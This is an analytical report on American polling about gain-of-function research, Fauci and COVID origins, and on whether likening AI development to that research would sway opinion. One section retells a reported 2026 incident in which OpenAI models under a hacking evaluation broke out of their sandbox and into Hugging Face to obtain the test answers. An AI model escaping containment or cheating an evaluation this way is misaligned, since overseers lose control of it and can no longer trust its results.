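Research on related subjects suggests that people don't turn against this kind of science as they learn about it. In *What do people think about genetic engineering?*, Ramos, Almeida and Olsson (2023) reviewed 53 publications reporting surveys about the genetic modification of humans and animals. On the whole, people who knew more about genetics, or were more aware of the technology, approved of it more.

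The link between awareness and approval is weak. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and one British survey from 2007 found a significant correlation in the opposite direction, with people who were more aware of genetics less likely to approve of gene therapy. Several older studies of genetically modified animals also found that the people most aware of the technology tended to reject it. None of the surveys was about making pathogens more dangerous, which is harder to approve of than curing an inherited disease.

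The review and the dual-use survey also measured different things. Ramos and colleagues compared people who already knew a lot with people who knew little, while MacIntyre's team followed the same people as they read a particular set of facts. People who know a lot about genetics have usually had more education and may already have trusted scientists, so their knowledge may not be why they approve. Both patterns appeared in the 2017 survey, where respondents as a group became more worried as they read, but by the end the better educated rated the risk of a laboratory accident lower than the others did.

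The review gives firmer evidence that people judge genetic engineering by its purpose. In most countries they accepted gene therapy for disease and rejected genetic enhancement, and they were generally more willing to accept modified animals for medicine than for food. If they judge virus research the same way, describing gain-of-function research without mentioning its purpose will produce more opposition. That would give advocates who use the comparison to argue for AI regulation a reason to omit the purpose, and AI companies a reason to include it in their replies.

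### Restricting the research, four years later

Rasmussen Reports and HarrisX asked in 2021 about funding gain-of-function research, while YouGov asked in May 2025 about restricting it. YouGov found that 34 percent of adult citizens favored restrictions and 43 percent opposed them. Support was 20 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 49 percent among Republicans. These levels of support are all within 7 points of the opposition to funding found in the 2021 polls.

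This is surprising, because "restricting" could mean anything from an extra safety review to a ban. Both people who wanted the research stopped and people who only wanted closer supervision should have supported it, so more people should have said yes than in 2021. One reason they didn't may be that the question appeared among many of the Trump administration's proposals.

The Democrats' answers suggest that many respondents were reacting to the administration. Democrats opposed restricting gain-of-function research by 59 to 20 percent and replacing government-run moon missions with commercial ones by 58 to 24 percent. Such similar results on unrelated issues are hard to explain unless many Democrats were judging both proposals by who had made them. Republicans were less predictable. Sixty-four percent supported reopening Alcatraz as a prison, but only 49 percent supported restricting the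 research, even though their president had just ordered restrictions and their party had campaigned on the issue for four years.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. People who dislike the research have to say that they support restricting it, and someone skimming a list could easily choose "oppose" to mean that they oppose making pathogens more harmful. This would make opposition to the research look smaller than it is. Estimating the size of the effect would require a second version of the question with the wording reversed.

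Whether opposition looks stable also depends on how people with no opinion are counted. Among those who took a side, 48 percent opposed funding in Rasmussen's 2021 poll and 44 percent favored restrictions in YouGov's. HarrisX, which didn't let respondents abstain, found 33 percent opposed. These polls suggest that roughly a third of the public has been willing to oppose the research, and that people with an opinion have been about evenly divided or somewhat in favor of it.

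Believing that the research caused the pandemic doesn't seem to be enough to make people want it stopped either. *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, published by the conservative advocacy group America's New Majority Project, argued that this belief made Americans more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research, but cited no poll that had asked them about one. About two weeks after its question on restrictions, YouGov found that 58 percent of Americans thought the virus definitely or probably came from a laboratory in China, 24 points more than had supported restrictions. Many people must therefore have blamed a laboratory without wanting to restrict the research, or without connecting the two.

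Stricter oversight probably has more support than YouGov's figure suggests. In the 2017 survey, only 13 percent of the Americans and 4 percent of the Australians accepted do-it-yourself biology laboratories, where amateurs work largely under their own rules. MacIntyre and colleagues suggested that this might reflect trust in government regulation or a belief that such research belongs in official institutions. People who are comfortable with a university handling a dangerous virus may still want somebody to check its work, but it seems nobody has asked them about that directly in a national poll.

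### Money for laboratories in China

Support is much higher when the question is about China. In an October 2021 online poll of 1,200 registered voters, 62 percent favored banning federal funding for research by the Chinese government or the Chinese Communist Party, and 24 percent opposed a ban. Majorities of Democrats (56 percent), independents (61 percent) and Republicans (68 percent) favored it.

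However, the question didn't mention viruses, laboratories or gain-of-function research. A voter could have said yes while thinking of military technology, or because it seemed odd for American taxpayers to fund the Chinese government's research. Naming the Communist Party presumably also increased the share who said yes.

A broader question about research abroad drew much less support. In late May 2025, YouGov asked about banning US-based scientists from using federal grants to pay foreign research collaborators, and found 39 percent in favor and 40 percent against. This poll came more than three years after the one in 2021, under a different president, and some Democrats may again have been reacting to the Trump administration. But the 23-point difference suggests that much of the enthusiasm in 2021 was about China in particular. That part of the public's hostility seems least likely to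 extend to AI companies in California, since people worried about China might even want those companies to move faster.

Campaign groups have found even larger majorities by asking leading questions. The White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against taxpayer-funded animal experiments, commissioned a poll of 1,000 adults in September 2021. According to Townhall's *Poll*, respondents first read that American scientists had sent tax dollars to the Wuhan laboratory for "dangerous coronavirus experiments" and had refused to answer questions from Congress. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans then said Congress should subpoena scientists who had worked with the laboratory.

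Three months earlier, only 16 percent of Democrats had told Rasmussen Reports that the government should not fund the research. The two results are compatible, because calling a witness is a much smaller step than ending a line of research, and the introduction made refusing to testify sound like an admission of guilt. The 75 percent is therefore not evidence that both parties reject gain-of-function research.

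### Is there any poll on a full ban?

No known national poll asks directly whether to outlaw the research regardless of who funds it. Firms such as Harris and AP-NORC may have included the question in the long surveys they run throughout the year, but if so it has attracted little attention. Rasmussen Reports did not ask about a ban in its May 2026 survey. The Epoch Times surveyed its own readers in August 2026, but only those who chose to take part answered, so the results can't be used to estimate public opinion.

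The closest measure is from HarrisX, where 33 percent of respondents chose the option that the research "should stop". Some may have wanted a law against it, while others may only have meant that scientists should give it up.

Different wording might produce a much higher figure. In a reader's comment under Biosafety Now's *Specialist Opinion*, a volunteer who had questioned people in public places reported that half of them thought creating a pandemic virus in a laboratory should be a crime, and another fifth thought it should be banned. These figures are very weak evidence, because the volunteer gave no sample size and people who stop to talk about pandemics on the street aren't a representative sample. The volunteer also advised scientists to say "create a pandemic virus" instead of "gain-of-function" when speaking to the public. If a campaigner against the research finds that the term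 doesn't alarm people enough, it may not help campaigners against AI much either.

Opponents may object to the research itself or only to paying for it, and a survey on human gene editing offers a hint about which. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026) found that 41 percent of Americans disagreed at least somewhat with supporting federal funding for gene-editing research, and 38 percent disagreed with supporting industry funding. Overall opposition was nearly the same for both funding sources, though individual respondents may have had different reasons for each answer.

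Opinion on gain-of-function research could follow the same pattern, since the share of people who wanted the research stopped in late June 2021 was at least as large as the share who had opposed government funding for it three weeks earlier. If it does, most people who oppose public funding for the research would also object to it in a private laboratory. This would strengthen the comparison with AI, since most of the money for frontier AI is private.

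## Whether the hostility crosses party lines and lasts

Suspicion about how the pandemic began is common in both parties and has hardly faded since 2021, but most of it concerns Anthony Fauci, the federal government and China. No pollster appears to have tracked opinion of gain-of-function research itself over those years, so any claim that hostility to the research is broad and lasting must rely largely on polls about other things.

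### Five years of asking about Fauci

The only question a pollster has repeated from 2021 to 2026 is whether Fauci told the truth about US government funding for gain-of-function research. In Rasmussen Reports' *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth* (June 2021), 46 percent of likely voters said he had not. The table adds results from Rasmussen's *Fire Fauci?* (2021), *COVID Cover-Up* (2023) and May 2026 survey. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

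| Survey | Told the truth | Did not | Not sure | "Did not" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 40% | 46% | 15% | 53% |
| October 2021 | 33% | 49% | 19% | 60% |
| June 2023 | 39% | 47% | 15% | 55% |
| May 2026 | 36% | 43% | 21% | 54% |

The firm also asked the question in December 2022. In June 2023 it said its findings had changed little since then, so the December figures were presumably close to 39 and 47 percent.

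Rasmussen Reports said in 2026 that opinion had not changed significantly since 2021. That's true compared with June 2021, but the share who thought Fauci had not told the truth was 6 points lower than in October 2021, more than the 4 points or so that chance could explain. October may have been an unusually bad month for him. A few days before that survey, the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance had failed to promptly report an experiment in which an altered bat coronavirus made mice sicker. Fauci was also under attack over NIH-funded experiments on beagles, which were unrelated to lab leaks.

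The clearest change since 2023 is that more people are unsure. Voters may be forgetting the dispute, but the 2026 survey, unlike the 2023 survey, put the familiarity question and Fauci's definition first. Someone who has just admitted to knowing nothing about a subject may find it easier to answer "not sure" to the next question.

### Trust in a man, not a view of the research

A voter can think that Fauci misled Congress about the research and still want it to continue. In June 2021, 46 percent of voters said he had not told the truth, but only 31 percent opposed government funding, so at least 15 percent doubted him without opposing the funding. A voter can also oppose the research and think that Fauci answered honestly, given his narrow definition of it.

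The answers depend heavily on politics. In the May 2026 crosstabs from Rasmussen Reports, 74 percent of voters who strongly approved of Trump said Fauci had not told the truth about funding, compared with 19 percent of those who strongly disapproved. The gap was nearly as wide between voters with opposing views on vaccines. Of those who thought it very likely that COVID-19 vaccines had caused many unexplained deaths, 63 percent said Fauci had not told the truth about funding, compared with 13 percent of those who thought it not at all likely. Vaccine safety has no bearing on what the NIH paid for in Wuhan, so many people were probably answering based on whether they trust Fauci in general.

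Political Wire's *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of KFF polling on trust in Fauci. In April 2020, about 8 in 10 Americans trusted him for reliable information on the pandemic, with similar shares in both parties. Within two years, only about half of Americans and a quarter of Republicans did. By then he had become the face of the government's whole pandemic response, including measures that many Republicans resented, so the drop can't be attributed to gain-of-function research alone.

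More recently, distrust seems to have eased among Republicans. In the June 2023 Rasmussen poll, as reported by the right-wing news site The National Pulse, 67 percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats believed that Fauci had lied about the funding. In May 2026 the figures were 56 and 26 percent, with unaffiliated voters at 47 percent. The margin of error for a change within one party is about 7 points, so the 11-point fall among Republicans is probably not just sampling error, though the new question wording might have caused it. Republicans were a third of the sample, so a fall of that size lowers the national figure by nearly 4 points, which accounts for all of the decline since 2023.

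One would expect hostility to ease somewhat after Fauci retired and a Republican president suspended funding for the most dangerous work. If that is why it eased, hostility that people learned from a political fight may weaken once their side starts winning.

### Familiar voters are mostly just more decided

The full results from May 2026 don't support the idea that people turn against gain-of-function research as they learn about it, although voters who say they know the research well are more likely to distrust Fauci about it.

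| Familiarity with the research | Told the truth | Did not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very familiar | 38% | 57% | 4% |
| Somewhat familiar | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| Not very familiar | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Not at all familiar | 30% | 35% | 35% |

The very familiar were 22 percentage points more likely than the not at all familiar to say that Fauci did not tell the truth. They were also 8 points more likely to say that he did, because far fewer of them were unsure. Among those who took a side, 60 percent of the very familiar and 54 percent of the not at all familiar thought he had not told the truth.

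About 16 points of the 22-point gap come from the very familiar answering "not sure" less often. If they had taken a side as often as they did but divided like the unfamiliar, about 51 percent of them would have said that Fauci did not tell the truth, compared with 35 percent of the unfamiliar. The other 6 points reflect a different balance of opinion among those who took a side, and with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

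Party explains only 2 points of the gap in distrust of Fauci between voters who were very familiar with gain-of-function research and those who were not at all familiar with it. If Republicans, Democrats and unaffiliated voters had each answered at their group's average rate, regardless of familiarity, 43 percent of the very familiar and 41 percent of the not at all familiar would have distrusted him. But party is a crude measure of political views. Voters who strongly approve of Trump were three times as likely as those who strongly disapprove to call themselves very familiar with the research, and some of the familiar voters' distrust must come from this difference.

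Voters who had been to graduate school claimed more familiarity with the research than college or high school graduates, yet 52 percent of them said Fauci had told the truth and 31 percent said he hadn't. So knowing about the research, or claiming to, goes with trust in some groups and distrust in others.

### Belief in a laboratory origin

More people blame a laboratory for the pandemic than distrust Fauci about funding, and the same is true among Democrats. Morning Consult and YouGov have both polled repeatedly on the pandemic's origin. For *As COVID-19 Origins Get Another Look*, Morning Consult (2021) asked adults to choose between a leak from a Wuhan laboratory and natural transmission from animals, or say they didn't know. It asked again for *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again*. YouGov (2021) and YouGov (2023) asked whether it was true that the virus originated from a laboratory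 in China, and counted "definitely" and "probably" together. The newest YouGov result in the table comes from Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* A dash in the table means the published article gave no figure.

| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2020 | 49% | 33% | 48% | 72% |
| YouGov, May–June 2021 | 58% | 43% | 65% | 77% |
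| Morning Consult, June 2021 | 46% | 32% | – | 70% |
| Morning Consult, February 2023 | 44% | 32% | 38% | about 67% |
| YouGov, March 2023 | 66% | 53% | – | 85% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | 57% | 40% | 51% | 81% |

In its 2023 article, YouGov gave slightly higher totals for its first two polls, 54 and 59 percent. The 2025 total is listed as 57 percent in some places and 58 percent in others, presumably because of rounding. These differences don't change the overall picture.

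Morning Consult's figures are lower because its question also offered a natural origin. A person who leans slightly towards the laboratory may answer "don't know" to that question but tell YouGov that the claim is "probably true". In Morning Consult's 2023 poll, 43 percent of independents gave no opinion. The figures are highest when polls ask how likely a laboratory origin is. Rasmussen Reports' *COVID-19* (2022) found that 68 percent of likely voters thought it likely, and described this as mostly unchanged since May 2021. A month later the figure was 66 percent, in Rasmussen Reports' *COVID-19* (2023).

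Belief in a laboratory leak has been fairly steady within each poll series, apart from a rise in early 2023. That February, news outlets reported that the US Energy Department had concluded, with low confidence, that a leak was the likely cause of the pandemic. The next month, the Washington Times (2023) reported a TIPP Insights poll in which 52 percent of Americans backed the laboratory theory, up from 44 percent in May 2021. YouGov's figure was also at its highest then, although the firm noted that similar shares had believed the theory before the news. By May 2025 the figure had returned to about its 2021 level. Neither YouGov nor Morning Consult seems to have published a result for 2026.

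The belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory only partly crosses party lines. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in YouGov's polls was 39 points in 2020, 34 in 2021, 32 in 2023 and 41 in 2025. It widened after 2023 mostly because the share of Democrats who blamed a laboratory fell by 13 points. In 2023, Democrats were hearing about the theory from agencies under a Democratic president. In April 2025, the Trump White House launched a website presenting the theory as the truth, which may have turned some Democrats against it. If so, a Republican campaign against gain-of-function research could also reduce Democratic hostility to that research.

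### Agreement that officials hid something

Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether the government has been honest. In May 2026, 63 percent of likely voters told Rasmussen Reports that some US officials were probably involved in covering up China's role in the pandemic, compared with 66 percent three years earlier. Seventy-eight percent of Republicans thought so, as did 58 percent of unaffiliated voters and 53 percent of Democrats.

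The pollster Scott Rasmussen, who left Rasmussen Reports years ago and now runs a separate firm, found a similar pattern. In *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for June 28, 2021* (Rasmussen, 2021), 57 percent of voters, and 45 percent of Democrats, thought it likely that there had been a cover-up of the possibility that the virus was created in a Wuhan laboratory. The total was 61 percent in May 2024, according to *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for June 10, 2024* (Rasmussen, 2024).

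These questions are easy to agree with, because "some U.S. officials" could mean two people and "somewhat likely" commits a respondent to very little. Only 35 percent of Democrats called a cover-up very likely in 2026, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. Still, the suspicion has lasted and has a following in both parties. In YouGov's May 2025 poll, 55 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had little or no trust in what the government says about the origins of COVID-19. In 2021, 80 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans told Morning Consult that they wanted an official investigation.

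The parties agree most about investigating, less about whether a laboratory was to blame, and least about Fauci. None of these positions is a judgement on the experiments themselves. An advocate of AI regulation could perhaps appeal to the distrust of officials and experts, but that argument would be about honesty, while the gain-of-function comparison is about the danger of making something more capable.

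### From "it came from a laboratory" to "stop the research"

In June 2021, when several firms asked about both subjects within about a month, far more people blamed a laboratory for the pandemic than supported a ban on gain-of-function research, as was also true in May 2025. America's New Majority Project's argument that blaming a laboratory leads people towards a ban is still intuitive, since few people want to repeat an experiment they think killed millions.

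Between 46 and 58 percent of adults blamed a laboratory for the virus then, while 31 percent of likely voters opposed funding for the research. Even if every opponent of funding also blamed a laboratory, between a third and nearly half of those who blamed one did not oppose funding. The true share must be higher, because some opponents surely thought the virus was natural. Many Republicans who blamed a laboratory also did not oppose funding, since at least 70 percent of Republicans blamed one and 44 percent opposed funding.

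Many believers may not have known what gain-of-function research was, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Opposition was hardly higher in the HarrisX poll, which described the research, though its mention of cures may have won some people over.

A better explanation is that "it came from a laboratory" covers several different beliefs. In its 2021 poll YouGov also asked how the virus had emerged:

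- 24 percent thought somebody had created it in a laboratory and released it on purpose;
- 18 percent thought somebody had created it and it had escaped by accident;
- 12 percent thought it was a natural virus that had escaped by accident from a laboratory studying it;
- 13 percent thought it had passed to humans in the wild.

Only the belief that a created virus escaped by accident leads directly to the conclusion that researchers should stop making viruses more dangerous. A person who thinks a natural virus escaped has reason to want safer laboratories, but no particular reason to oppose gain-of-function research. Someone who thinks China released the virus deliberately will probably see the pandemic as an attack. They might want to punish China, or even want American scientists to do more research to prepare for the next attack.

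In a March 2023 YouGov poll, Americans said by 46 to 34 percent that the virus had been released deliberately. Two-thirds of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats agreed. TIPP found that more than half of those who backed the laboratory theory thought the release was deliberate, while 31 percent thought it was an accident. The people angriest about the laboratory may therefore be angry mostly at China.

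About half of Americans already blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic in May 2020, a year before Paul and Fauci's argument made gain-of-function research a national story. They evidently didn't need a view of the research to believe this, so there's no reason to assume that they formed one afterwards.

The two opinions may still be related. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to hold both, and blaming a laboratory could make a person somewhat more willing to restrict the research without fully determining their view. Comparing totals from different polls can't measure this link. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and check whether the link remains among people of the same party. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that some intelligence agencies favor a laboratory origin, then ask everyone whether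 the research should continue.

### Stable totals can hide unstable people

Rasmussen Reports questioned a new sample in each poll, so a steady percentage doesn't mean that the same people kept giving the same answer. If a tenth of voters had come to trust Fauci since 2021 and another tenth had stopped, the totals would be the same.

In the extreme case, many respondents have no opinion at all. Suppose a share *c* of voters have fixed views on Fauci's truthfulness and the rest answer at random each time. Suppose also that both groups divide as the May 2026 sample did, with 36 percent saying he told the truth, 43 percent saying he did not and 21 percent unsure. The share of voters who would give the same answer in two surveys is

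*c* + (1 − *c*) × (0.36² + 0.43² + 0.21²) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.36

If every voter has a fixed view, all of them would give the same answer if asked again. If half have one, 68 percent of voters would repeat their answer, and if nobody does, 36 percent would still repeat it by chance. The published totals would be the same in all three cases, apart from sampling error.

This is a realistic worry. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, while random answers would have produced 10 in 20. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the totals hardly changed, but the pattern of individual answers suggested a small group with firm opinions and a much larger one answering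 more or less at random.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that Converse had judged the public too harshly. He attributed unstable answers mainly to vague survey questions, which a person with a steady opinion may answer differently on different days. Both explanations might apply here. The term "gain-of-function research" is vague enough to confuse someone with firm views on laboratory safety, and many people have no views on it because the subject is obscure.

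People can form an opinion of Fauci more easily than of gain-of-function research, and views of famous politicians and parties tend to last longer than views on policy. Answers about his truthfulness may therefore be fairly stable in individuals as well. We could infer little from that about opinions of the research, which people have had much less reason to form.

### What a panel would need to measure

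To find out whether the hostility lasts, researchers need a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly over months or years. MacIntyre's team questioned people more than once, but within a single survey and with alarming material in between, so their results can't show how opinions hold up in ordinary life.

A panel needs at least three rounds of questions to separate people who changed their minds from people who were guessing. Some voters may say in one round that Fauci told the truth and in the next that he did not. If they changed their minds, most should repeat the second answer in a third round, whereas only 43 percent would if they were guessing in the proportions above. The rounds also need to be far enough apart that people don't just remember their previous answers.

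The survey would also need questions about the research itself, worded the same way each time and with a "not sure" option. It should ask separately about a funding ban, a full ban, and trust in Fauci. Researchers could then see whether people who come to trust Fauci more also become less hostile to the research. If they do, the hostility depends on him and may not outlast his time in the news. About 1,500 people would have to complete every round to give about 500 in each party group, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

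Suitable panels already exist. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH Spring 2023 Methodology Topline* (2023) describes one that recruits people through randomly chosen addresses and had reached its tenth round by then. Some panel members drop out, and others start paying more attention to subjects they expect to be asked about again. But adding two or three questions to an existing panel would cost little and would answer a question that five years of separate polls have left open.

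### After July 2026

Public trust in Fauci has slipped since the new federal policy and his appearance before the Senate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center recorded the drop in August, after readings between 54 and 58 percent since February 2025, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The politics have become more partisan. Senators voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt, as WUSF's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026) reported, and the public was almost as divided. In a poll that Rasmussen Reports published on the day of the vote, 46 percent of likely voters wanted him prosecuted for contempt and 41 percent did not. More Americans still trusted Fauci than Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the official now in charge of federal health policy. When the Angus Reid Institute asked which of the two they trusted more for public health guidance,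 35 percent chose Fauci, 23 percent chose Kennedy and 42 percent chose neither.

No poll since July seems to have asked whether people want gain-of-function research stopped, or to have repeated the question about Fauci's truthfulness. The hearing might have strengthened opposition to the research among Republicans, but the new policy could equally have weakened it, since the government has now done much of what they were asking for.

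## Whether a borrowed label changes opinions

Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing AI development to gain-of-function research changes what people think about AI. Experiments on other metaphors and labels suggest that the phrase alone would have a small effect, which might help with conservatives and hurt with liberals. A concrete story about something dangerous escaping a laboratory would probably have a larger effect, whether or not it used the phrase.

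### The comparison in use

Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, makes the comparison at length in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He writes that AI developers, like Fauci and the virologists he supported, are pushing a technology to its limits "without any clear restraint", and that AI has already had its own "lab leaks".

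His main example is an incident from July 2026, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff describes in more detail in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack into computers. It had switched off many of their usual safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the answers to the test.

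Borelli doesn't want to ban AI, and he says the government should not repeat the "extreme approach" it took to gain-of-function research. He asks for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and wants Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. Eventually he would like "speed limits" and "brakes" on development, so long as China accepts limits too.

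The policy he calls extreme only withholds federal money from the most dangerous work. The same policy for AI would hardly affect the leading companies, which are funded by private investment and sales, whereas his own proposals sound milder but would bind them. He uses gain-of-function research as a warning, not as a model for legislation. A reader could agree fully with him about the resemblance and still want much more or much less regulation than he does.

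Other writers in 2026 drew similar comparisons. Rogoff called the July incident "eerily reminiscent" of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which he described as unproven, and blamed human error and hubris in both cases. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* says that security researchers have begun to call this kind of failure an "AI lab leak", but names none who do. It also claims that the comparison with COVID-19 is "doing real work" in the argument over regulation, but cites no poll or vote that it influenced.

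In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI incidents as if viruses had escaped from competing laboratories. After each leak, an imaginary passer-by becomes more convinced that the laboratories need outside supervision. Rasmussen complains that people who say virologists can't regulate themselves tolerate much worse from AI companies. She also stresses that virologists already work under several layers of rules. So even a defender of virology can use the comparison, in her case to turn suspicion away from her own field.

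All four writers rely more on the idea of a leak than on gain of function. A leak is a failure to contain something, while "gain of function" is about making it more dangerous. Since many more Americans blame a laboratory for the pandemic than oppose the research, "lab leak" is probably the more useful phrase for a campaigner. But it suggests better containment as the remedy, such as stronger sandboxes, and an AI company could agree to that while continuing to build more capable systems. An advocate who wants to limit the capabilities themselves needs the comparison to gain of function, even though it is less familiar.

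### Does the term fit AI?

People who worry about AI have asked this too. The forum LessWrong often discusses AI risk, and an earlier post there, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, considers the abilities a system would need to disempower humanity. A researcher might build some of these abilities into a system to test whether a method can detect them. The post's author thought this would obviously be gain-of-function research, but couldn't see how else anyone would test the method. Virologists used much the same argument to defend the bird flu experiments.

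In a reply, another user preferred a narrow definition, under which bacteria that gain the ability to make insulin don't count because nobody is worried about insulin. The equivalent in AI would be training a system to do something dangerous, such as finding undiscovered software flaws.

Under the narrow definition, much of AI development doesn't count, since teaching a model to translate or summarize is closer to the insulin case. The best match is work in which developers deliberately bring out dangerous abilities, often to make systems safer. OpenAI's test in July was a safety evaluation of this sort. The label could therefore do the most harm to the reputation of safety researchers. Under the broad definition, every improvement to an AI system counts, but then the term covers so much harmless work that it's no longer a reason for alarm. An opponent of regulation could exploit the ambiguity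 by asking which definition the speaker means, and the discussion might turn into a quarrel like the one between Rand Paul and Fauci.

The scale of harm is another weak point. COVID-19 killed millions of people, whereas the models in the July incident did no serious harm, as Rogoff acknowledges. IBTimes UK argues that an AI leak could be harder to contain, because a pathogen needs a host and time to spread while an AI agent needs only an open connection. But that argument is about future incidents. A skeptic can agree that the two kinds of leak have similar causes and still think that AI leaks are a minor problem.

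Listeners could also mistake the comparison for a different warning, that AI will help people do actual pathogen research. That link is real and often in the news. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) mentions both AI-enabled bioweapons and the growing number of laboratories doing gain-of-function work. Opponents of such work may even see AI companies as allies. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson praises Anthropic for publicizing suspicious uses of its models in biology, several of which involved viruses, and criticizes the academics who played them down.

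### Three ways a label could work

A speaker who calls AI development "gain-of-function research" might remind listeners of a judgement they have already made, give them a story about how disasters happen, or signal the speaker's own political side.

A borrowed label requires the most from listeners when it relies on a judgement they already hold. They have to know the phrase, oppose the research, and agree that AI is similar enough to be judged the same way. No pollster has measured how many people both know the phrase and oppose the research.

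Even people who meet the first two conditions may refuse the last step. The science writer Matt Ridley thinks a laboratory probably caused the pandemic and has complained that there is almost no debate about regulating high-risk virology. After the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, he wrote in The Spectator that the world was in a "moral panic" about AI, although the danger from research on viruses was far more immediate. Ridley might have changed his mind after the incidents of 2026, but his example shows that someone can be very hostile to the research without worrying about AI.

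A causal story requires listeners to know much less. In rough outline, researchers make something more dangerous in order to study it and trust their containment, but it gets out and harms outsiders. A listener who has never heard the phrase "gain of function" can follow this story, because a speaker can tell it in a few sentences and nearly everyone remembers the pandemic. It also explains how intelligent people with good intentions could cause a catastrophe, which a bare warning about AI does not.

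Listeners have to find the story plausible and have the same story in mind as the speaker. The many Americans who think the virus was released deliberately may have learned from the pandemic that a hostile government will use whatever its laboratories produce. Applied to AI, that lesson is an argument for staying ahead of China.

Listeners can take "gain-of-function" as a political signal without knowing what the research involves, because they only need to associate the phrase with a side. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 as a story of deception for some people and of disinformation for others. The first group might hear the phrase and conclude that the speaker is on their side, while the second group might stop listening.

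This could help an advocate addressing conservatives. Borelli concedes that Republicans don't like to lead on regulation, then points to Trump's action on gain-of-function research as a case where doing so was justified. His readers get a precedent from their own side, which may matter more to them than how closely AI resembles gain-of-function research.

The same signal is riskier with a general audience. AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. Using a phrase that far more Republicans than Democrats claim to know could help make AI strongly polarizing.

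### What experiments on metaphors have found

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy opinions comes from experiments that the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011. They gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and asked what the city should do. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it.

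People who read a report describing crime as a beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to suggest tougher law enforcement than those who read one describing it as a virus. The virus group more often wanted to find the root causes and introduce social reforms. Few people in either group thought the metaphor had affected their answer, and most said the statistics had. The metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report.

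The causal explanation seems to apply here. People can know that beasts should be caught without having political opinions about them. If the gain-of-function comparison works the same way, it should come at the start of an argument, where it can shape how people understand the facts that follow.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues doubted the design, and in 2014 they reported four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the text without a metaphor to see whether either metaphor changed what people would otherwise have thought. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favorable to enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new data that again pointed to an effect. The disagreement is unresolved, but an effect that depends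 this much on the details of the study is unlikely to be large in ordinary life.

Reviews of the wider literature also point to a small effect. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the available experiments in 2002 and found that messages with a metaphor were more persuasive than literal ones, with an average correlation of 0.07, which amounts to a shift in opinion of about 0.14 standard deviations. If half of an audience would support a proposal after a literal message, and opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would raise support to about 56 percent. Most of these effects were measured right after people read a text, with no opponent there to attack the metaphor.

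People use metaphors for AI that match their feelings about it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 of these metaphors over a year, and Americans who described AI as a thief tended to trust it less. But they probably chose that metaphor because they already distrusted AI, and hearing someone else use it might not have affected them. Likewise, people who spontaneously compare AI to gain-of-function research are probably expressing an opinion they already hold, and hearing the comparison from someone else might not have changed it.

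### What experiments on labels have found

In September 2013, the television network CNBC asked half of a sample of Americans about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act", two names for the same law.

| | "Obamacare" | "Affordable Care Act" |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 29% | 22% |
| Oppose | 46% | 37% |
| Don't know what it is | 12% | 30% |

Calling the law "Obamacare" instead of the "Affordable Care Act" raised opposition by 9 points and support by 7. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 17 points under "Obamacare" and 15 under the official name, a difference that could easily be chance. So the politically loaded label made people more likely to take a side without changing the overall balance much. As a label for AI, "gain-of-function research" would have two disadvantages. "Obamacare" was far better known than the law's official name, while in May 2026 a majority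 of likely voters were unfamiliar with gain-of-function research. Anyone could also confirm that Obamacare was the Affordable Care Act, whereas the claim that AI is gain-of-function research is open to dispute.

A label can also affect opinions in one party but not the other. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues reported in 2011 that 60 percent of Republicans agreed that "climate change" was real, but only 44 percent agreed when the question said "global warming". About 87 percent of Democrats agreed with either wording. The words' meanings may explain part of this difference, because a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" more than "change". The phrase "gain-of-function" has much less everyday meaning, so political associations would presumably account for more of its effect.

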